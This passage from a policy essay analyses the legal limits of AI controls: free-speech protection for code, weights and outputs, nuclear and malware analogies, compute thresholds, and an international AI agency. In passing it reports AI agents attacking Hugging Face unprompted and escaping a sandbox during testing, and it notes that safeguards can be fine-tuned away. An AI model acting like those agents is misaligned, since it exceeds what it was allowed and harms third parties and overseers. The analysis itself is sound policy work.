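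Training code is more vulnerable to restriction than a paper because a computer can run it. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect it, since people write it, discuss it and learn it in graduate courses, but they add that a company's proprietary code may raise different concerns from academic work like Bernstein's. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did. That program could unlock a DVD as soon as somebody ran it. Training code can't produce a model without data and a great deal of computing power, and the same code can train a harmless model, so a judge should be slower to treat publishing it as handing over a weapon.

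### Model weights

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights. People don't use weights to explain ideas to each other, and even specialists largely cannot interpret them. Weights determine what a machine computes, so Mark and Scher liken them to object code. They also compare a model to a skyscraper, whose design may be expressive but whose lift shafts and fire exits the city can still regulate.

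They report the main reply themselves, which is that a lift shaft has nothing to do with a building's message, but a language model's function is to produce language, so nobody can regulate how it works without also regulating its expression. A second reply, about readability, is that nobody can read the data on a game disc either, yet the Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) that video games are protected speech. This comparison helps developers only partly, because a game's designers created the scenes that players see, whereas a model's developer does not know what the model will write.

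Weights can also communicate a scientific result. A researcher who claims to have removed dangerous biological knowledge from a model might publish the weights so that others can try to recover that knowledge, just as cryptographers compile each other's code and attack it. Her free-speech claim would be close to Bernstein's and much stronger than that of a company releasing a commercial assistant. Mark and Scher's argument is therefore sound for most releases but too broad as a rule for all weights.

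Even if courts treated model weights as protected speech, a control on them could survive. A rule that covers models trained with more than a certain amount of computing doesn't depend on what a model says, so a judge would probably treat it as content-neutral. Since the encryption cases, judges have usually accepted such rules. Mark and Scher cite, among others, a 2008 ruling that let prosecutors pursue an engineer for exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor, despite his argument that code is speech.

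Mark and Scher rely more heavily on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government ban even peaceful legal training for designated terrorist groups. They think that publishing a dangerous model would raise the same concern, because it would give such groups a resource. But the Court emphasised that the ban covered help given to those groups or in coordination with them, and did not cover independent speech. An open-weight release is addressed to everybody, so *Holder* is better support for a rule against serving a named group through a hosted model.

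Current export law mostly avoids the free-speech problem because, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, it generally does not cover published software. The Harvard Law Review essay on the Anthropic order describes that exclusion, and the sanctions exemption for informational materials, as ways of writing First Amendment values into the rules.

### A model's answers

It's unclear whose speech a model's answer is, even though answers look like the easiest case because they consist of words. Mark and Scher reject the idea that a model has rights of its own. They think the First Amendment protects its text as the speech of the person using it, much as it protects a picture made with a paintbrush. This fits a user who asks for a pamphlet and publishes it, but it fits poorly when someone asks a factual question, because that person is trying to learn something rather than say it.

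The right to receive information covers that second case better, and Mark and Scher call it perhaps the most compelling argument. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The ruling rested on the American readers' rights, so the foreign authors' rights did not matter. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but she let its developer rely on its users' right to receive that output.

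The argument from listeners' rights is weakest where export law applies. The Supreme Court has said that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution, so a French customer of an American model could not claim a right to its answers. An American who wants to use a Chinese model could claim that right, and so could a foreign student in Boston. A developer challenging an export order would do better to claim that the answers are its own speech, but it would then have to explain why words that nobody at the company chose or read count as its speech.

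Free-speech law gives less protection to AI answers that nobody reads. In *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), a federal appeals court considered a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers meant customers to follow its signals mechanically, and the court did not treat the signals as protected speech. An AI agent's commands to a server are even further from ordinary communication, so rules on what agents may do online raise little difficulty under free-speech law.

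Instructions for making a biological weapon are a harder case. Mark and Scher accept that they would still be speech and that a rule against them would probably have to pass strict scrutiny. They expect a precise rule to survive, since stopping such weapons is a compelling interest and the Court does not demand perfect tailoring. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was not precise. If the AI's answers were protected speech, the government would have had to explain why it restricted help with contracts and homework to address a hacking problem.

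### The most and least exposed controls

| Control | Main free-speech issue | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on exporting chips or renting them to foreign companies | None, since hardware is not speech | Very low |
| Rules on securing weights or isolating hacking tests | They govern conduct inside the company | Low |
| Ban on serving named hostile groups through a hosted model | Users' access to information, though *Holder* favours the government | Low to moderate |
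| Licence before publishing weights | Whether weights are expressive, and whether the procedure is fair | Moderate |
| Ban on all foreign use of a general model | It covers mostly harmless answers | Moderate to high |
| Classifying privately funded research papers | It is a direct ban on scientific publication | Very high |

Mandatory safety tests are harder to classify under free-speech law. Mark and Scher argue that a test for scheming or weapons skills examines conduct, unlike the censorship built into the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which would not discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. They concede that conduct is difficult to separate from speech here because a model's conduct consists mostly of text. Training a model to pass a test can also change its answers on unrelated subjects, including politics. Published pass marks would limit the risk of political censorship, whereas a power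 to refuse any model that officials consider unsafe would let them reject one for its politics and give another reason.

Reporting duties can be challenged too, because the First Amendment also restricts laws that force people to speak. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism. A duty to disclose test results or an agent's escape is easier to defend, since those are facts about the developer's own product.

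A law requiring a license to publish model weights could meet the *Freedman* test if Congress set criteria and a deadline and provided for prompt court review of refusals. The order against Anthropic had none of these safeguards. The encryption rules that the judges rejected in 1999 had at least set officials an initial deadline.

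## Where do the nuclear and virus comparisons hold or fail?

Congress has never written a law for anything quite like a frontier model, so drafters of AI bills borrow from laws on other dangerous things. They borrow most often from nuclear law, while malware law is the closest precedent involving software. A borrowed rule works only if AI shares the feature that made the rule work originally. For example, plutonium licences work partly because plutonium can't be copied.

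| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Computer viruses | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | None | Advanced chips, mainly for training |
| Copying | Every bomb needs new material | Free | Free for anyone who has the weights |
| Detectability | Plants and material leave physical traces | Writing one leaves none, though infections show | Very large data centres show; small ones and copied files do not |
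| Developers | Governments | Individuals, gangs and governments | Mostly private companies |
| Civilian value | High for reactors, none for bombs | Almost none outside research | Very high, and from the same model that can do harm |
| Need for a human user | Somebody must detonate it | Somebody must release it; a worm then spreads alone | Usually, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to |
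| Definition in advance | By isotope and quantity | By what the author built it to do | Poor, because developers learn a model's abilities by testing it |
| Undoing a release | Possible for material, impossible for a design | Impossible, but defenders can block it | Possible for a hosted model, impossible for published weights |

Training a frontier model is somewhat like making a bomb, because both take equipment that few people have. Sharing the finished weights is more like sharing a virus. Controls modelled on nuclear law are therefore most likely to work before a developer releases a model's weights, and lose most of their effect afterwards.

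*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz defends the comparison even where the technologies differ, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. That is a good defence of the research, but a legislator who wants to copy a particular rule still has to compare the two technologies feature by feature.

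### Are chips AI's uranium?

Mark and Scher write that if chips are "the fissile material of the future", advances in algorithms are the nuclear science. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept the comparison between chips and fissile material, although they think AI and nuclear weapons are more different than alike. Building a bomb or a large model takes finite physical inputs, and they estimate that the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power.

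In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. They argue that AI has no such input. Smugglers have reportedly taken many advanced Nvidia chips to China, Chinese manufacturers may catch up in time, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

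The chip supply is nevertheless very concentrated. Horowitz and Kahn themselves note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Nine countries, by contrast, have obtained enough nuclear material for weapons. For now, a few governments probably have more control over new advanced chips than the nuclear suppliers ever had over uranium. Their advantage is likely to shrink, whereas a plutonium bomb will still need plutonium in fifty years.

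A chip is closer to a centrifuge than to uranium because it can be reused, whereas the uranium or plutonium in a bomb is used up. Training a model on chips produces a file of weights, and running the model then takes far fewer chips than training it did. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on computing hardware, concede that nothing in the nuclear field quite matches the release of trained weights.

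The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran restricted the number and type of centrifuges that Iran could run and capped its stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms. Since November 2026, American export rules have limited the computing that a Chinese company can rent abroad, but they have no list entry for the weights of a finished model, which are the product of that computing.

### Eight kilograms and twelve million units

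The International Atomic Energy Agency sets its significant quantity for plutonium at eight kilograms. The closest thing in American chip rules is the November 2026 threshold of 12 million units of processing performance, or 758 Nvidia H100 chips, for data centres serving Chinese companies.

Better engineering weakens both thresholds. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, advanced weapons programmes can use as little as 3.5 kilograms of plutonium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* records that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the IAEA should divide its figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by about eight, which would cut the plutonium figure to one kilogram. But the physics of the chain reaction limits how far designers can reduce the material needed, and the IAEA has kept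 its eight-kilogram figure for plutonium since the 1970s.

AI developers have improved much faster. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, the eightfold reduction that critics of the IAEA wanted would take two years. The table applies the estimate to a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train with late-2026 methods, and assumes the chips run at full speed.

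| | November 2026 | Two years later | Four years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time 758 H100s need to train an equally good model | 4.2 years | 6 months | 24 days |
| Threshold that would keep the time at 4.2 years | 12 million units (758 chips) | 1.5 million units (95 chips) | 190,000 units (12 chips) |

In four years, a regulator who wanted the same protection would have to control as few as a dozen chips, which fit in two servers. A rule that strict would cover many ordinary businesses.

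The estimate is uncertain. Epoch's range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, and at 14 months the eightfold reduction would take three and a half years. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the measured progress came from methods that help mainly at large scale, and concluded that small models had improved far more slowly than people assumed. If they are right, a threshold for a small cluster of chips will last longer than the table suggests.

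Even so, 758 chips are enough for serious work. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in late 2024 took about 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, which have the same peak speed as H100s. At that rate, 758 chips would finish the run in five months. The 2.8 million hours exclude DeepSeek's earlier experiments, which probably used a lot of computing too. Running a finished model takes much less computing. Epoch found in 2025 that open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card matched the benchmark scores of frontier models within about a year.

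Whether a threshold has failed depends on its purpose. More efficient training also helps the leading companies, so a customer with 758 chips will still be far behind a company with hundreds of thousands. A threshold meant to preserve that lead can still work as training becomes more efficient. But if the aim is to keep a rival from gaining a particular ability, such as writing new exploits, the threshold loses its effect unless officials keep lowering it.

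Congress could safely write a quantity of plutonium into a statute, but it should leave a computing threshold to regulations and require officials to review it often. Official numbers already vary greatly. Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* reports that the January 2025 rule would have capped many countries at 790 million units of computing power through 2027, or nearly 50,000 H100s, but would have let a buyer order up to about 1,700 H100s without counting them towards that cap. The two limits had different targets, so the second number is not simply a correction of the first.

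### What an inspector could find

Nuclear work leaves evidence. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* notes that the by-products often remain radioactive for long periods and can contaminate the surroundings. Inspectors can examine used fuel to estimate how long a reactor burned it, and in 2003 they detected particles of enriched uranium at Iranian sites. A chip gives off no radiation and keeps no lasting record of the models trained on it.

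An inspector could still look for electricity use and cooling equipment. A data centre with 100,000 H100s needs well over 100 megawatts and is hard to hide. But 758 chips with their servers and cooling need roughly one megawatt, about as much as 800 American homes, and would not stand out in a business park. Satellites can therefore help find frontier training but are almost useless for enforcing the November 2026 threshold.

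Governments would have to rely on declarations and records, as the IAEA does. Malaysia's trade minister has announced that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Iraq's secret nuclear programme showed the weakness of declarations. A chip-accounting law would need purchase records from the manufacturers so officials could find chips missing from a country's declaration.

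Hatz's review includes a more optimistic study of nuclear arms control by Mauricio Baker. Baker thought governments might reduce the problem of verifying AI agreements to one they had already managed with nuclear weapons, if they focused on chips and developed the technical methods in advance. Preparing early matters as much as focusing on chips, because governments would struggle to reconstruct the history of chips that factories had sold years earlier without records.

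### Published weights and published viruses

The comparison with viruses is strongest for open-weight releases. Anyone can easily copy a virus or a file of weights, and the person who posted it cannot get the copies back. The comparison is much weaker when it comes to purpose. A virus writer decides what the virus does, so a court can infer a criminal purpose from the code. With a general-purpose model, the user makes that decision later, and most users want help with ordinary work. Klyman and Piliero point out that a system that helps scientists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. This is why the Budapest Convention's test for hacking tools covers a banking virus but not a general-purpose model.

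A virus also tends to become less useful once it is public, because antivirus companies add it to their databases and software makers repair the flaw it exploits. These measures would not neutralise a capable model, which could write new code for the next flaw. But defenders can also use a published model to find and repair flaws before attackers find them. Viruses aren't used to repair computers, so a law that treated weights as malware would take away a tool that defenders need.

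Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users who download the model can cheaply remove these safeguards by fine-tuning it, as Klyman and Piliero explain. They go too far in extending this worry to companies that do not release their weights, because customers can fine-tune a hosted model only if the company allows it.

A law on open-weight releases should therefore require tests before publication, including tests of the model with its safeguards removed. A ban on possession works for plutonium but would not work once thousands of people had downloaded the weights. At that point the useful controls are on what an attacker needs next. Zhang and Henderson suggest shifting the emphasis of governance from restricting information to such downstream measures. Examples would be faster repair of vulnerable software and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

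### Defining the dangerous item

The line between civil and military nuclear programmes is less sharp than Klyman and Piliero suggest. They think this line made nuclear law's task easier, and they cite bomb-grade enrichment and the reprocessing of used fuel as steps with no peaceful purpose. But France reprocesses fuel to reuse plutonium in power reactors, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation puts about 316 of the world's 540 tonnes of separated plutonium in civilian programmes. The centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material if they run for longer.

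Nuclear regulators know which isotopes sustain a chain reaction and can weigh them. An AI regulator can measure the computing used to train a model, but can't tell from that whether the model can plan an attack. A computing threshold is better used to decide who must test a model, with any restriction depending on the results. Such a law would have two triggers, training and a proven capability, and neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the laws on malware combine them in that way.

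Horowitz and Kahn add that even a crude old bomb transforms a country's position, whereas a slightly worse AI model is only slightly less useful. Nuclear law can therefore aim to keep a country from ever getting a bomb, but AI export controls can only delay a country's progress. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might change this by giving its first owner a lasting advantage, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

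They also remark that physics doctorates help countries build weapons, yet nobody regulates degrees as weapons. But American law restricts what physicists may do with their knowledge. Under Part 810, an engineer needs permission to help many foreign nuclear programmes, even if she learned everything at a public university. The same approach would suit experts who help a foreign army build AI weapons, but not people who teach others to train models, since that teaching mostly serves ordinary business.

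### Reactors and accidents

For AI accidents, a nuclear reactor is a better comparison than the bomb, which lawyers usually use. A reactor can cause great harm even when everyone involved wants it to run safely, just as OpenAI's testers presumably wanted their agents to stay in the sandbox. Mark and Scher cite the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's requirements for accident-prevention features and for permits both to build and to operate a reactor. As AI equivalents, they suggest isolating systems from outside networks and preventing models from escaping.

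Hatz describes a study that recommends affirmative safety, under which the operator must show in advance that a risk is below a set limit. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, who could not yet meet it as a reactor operator does. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail from long experience with pumps, but nobody has comparable figures for how often a new model will depart from its assigned task.

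Nuclear liability law may be easier to copy. Hatz reports a proposal by Cristian Trout based on regimes that make the operator responsible for an accident, limit the total it must pay and require insurance or a government guarantee. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up such a system in the United States. Under a similar AI law, Hugging Face would not have had to prove a guilty state of mind to claim compensation. The weakness is the limit on payments, which passes the largest losses to victims or taxpayers and gives the company less reason to prevent them.

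### Private laboratories

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 could begin with a state monopoly because governments had built the first nuclear weapons and owned the material, whereas companies built today's frontier models. The journalist Derek Thompson told Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that people in the industry use the nuclear comparison to support export controls and international cooperation, but that it also clearly supports taking AI out of private hands.

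Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, rejects that conclusion. In notes on his essay, *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), he accepts that private companies are not ideal guardians of superintelligence but thinks the Pentagon is no better. He compares AI to industrialisation, which free societies governed by regulating specific dangerous uses, without giving the state a right to requisition factories. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares AI's effect on policy both to the effect nuclear weapons had on geopolitics and to the effect the industrial revolution had on the economy.

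Patel's comparison describes AI's civilian value better than the nuclear one does. It is less helpful for harm that happens before anyone uses a product, such as an escape during an internal test, because a law on uses would have nothing to regulate yet. If the government nationalised AI companies, the Constitution would require it to compensate their owners. Congress largely avoided this problem in 1946, when there was almost no private nuclear industry, but the leading AI companies are worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

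### An IAEA for AI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for an international agency since 2023. Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence* reports that he told a summit in India in February 2026 that the world may need "something like the IAEA", able to respond quickly to change. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also cited the IAEA as an example.

Britain and the United States already test frontier models by voluntary agreement, and *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) argues that the other 191 UN member states should have the same assurance. The United Nations has produced principles on how to use AI but has no technical staff in the laboratories that build it. By contrast, IAEA inspectors work inside nuclear facilities and give countries without nuclear programmes a guarantee they could not produce themselves. Accascina thinks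 laboratories would cooperate because they could cite the test results as a credential.

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, is less enthusiastic. In an interview with the Russian state news agency РИА Новости, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), he said he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He doubted that anyone could claim to manage Russian, Chinese and American developments together. The headline's claim that he opposes global control is stronger than his words. He wanted some common criteria and minimum guarantees from leading companies, much as the IAEA works with the Russian nuclear company Rosatom.

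Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control. Many scholars share that doubt. Hatz lists the usual objections, including the IAEA's trouble with enforcement, the speed of AI development and the lack of a shared view of the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima.

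Another difficulty is whom the agency would inspect. The five nuclear powers recognised by the non-proliferation treaty admit inspectors only where they choose, and two of them, the United States and China, have the most advanced AI laboratories. To test those laboratories' unreleased models, the agency would need a kind of access that the IAEA has never had at Los Alamos. Accascina's proposal therefore needs a treaty that binds the strongest states most, whereas the non-proliferation treaty binds them least.

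The nuclear bargain also gave the other countries access to civil nuclear energy. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz describes, would similarly share the benefits of AI with members that regulate frontier development, while members would jointly withhold essential inputs from states that stayed out. Hatz notes that this risks dividing the world between a technological club and everyone else. Altman warned in the same speech in India that concentrating AI in one company or country could lead to ruin, and a treaty that recognised a short list of AI powers would need to address that objection too.

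### Lessons from other treaties

In 2024 Akash Wasil and colleagues compared security agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on export controls. They examined each agreement's purpose, powers, governing structure and record of violations, and drew lessons about verification, the balance of power between members, incentives to join and adapting as technology changes.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows most clearly the danger of a ban without verification. Klyman and Piliero consider it a possible model for AI and suggest graded rules for laboratories, though they acknowledge that it has no agency for inspections and enforcement. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining, and other members had no inspectors to send. AI software is as easy to hide as a bacterial culture, so a ban without inspections would probably restrain mainly the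 governments that intended to comply.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 dealt with concealment by banning a whole class of land-based missiles, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads, so inspectors did not have to tell the two apart. Alan Hickey, whose study Hatz reviews, concludes that governments should make permitted and forbidden AI systems easier to distinguish. For AI, that might mean confining the largest training runs to registered data centres, so that any such run elsewhere would be a violation whatever its purpose. This would be much more disruptive than banning missiles, which have no civilian customers.

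Klyman and Piliero prefer agreements about behaviour, such as the American-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres rather than the ships themselves. They suggest adapting its notification rules to AI incidents and large training runs. They also cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. American officials later accused Chinese hackers of breaking that pledge, which suggests such promises need reliable ways to identify who breaks them.

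Treaties can also spread safety technology. The Americans told the Soviets about permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. But in another study that Hatz covers, Jeffrey Ding found that sharing more complex nuclear safety technology required close cooperation and trust, because each side risked revealing secrets. Many AI safety methods carry the same risk, since explaining how to control a model can reveal how it was built.

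The failed Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities, shows why a treaty's terms matter. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. China would see an AI treaty that froze the present distribution of chips in much the same way. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, wrote in June that there was little sign of an AI arms control agreement.

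The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes governments internationally responsible for what their companies do in space. A similar rule for AI may be easier to adopt, because it would not require anyone to give up a capability. If an American company's AI agents broke into Australian government websites, Australia could complain to the United States without first proving that anyone at the company had intended it. The US government would then have its own reason to supervise tests that US criminal law barely covers.
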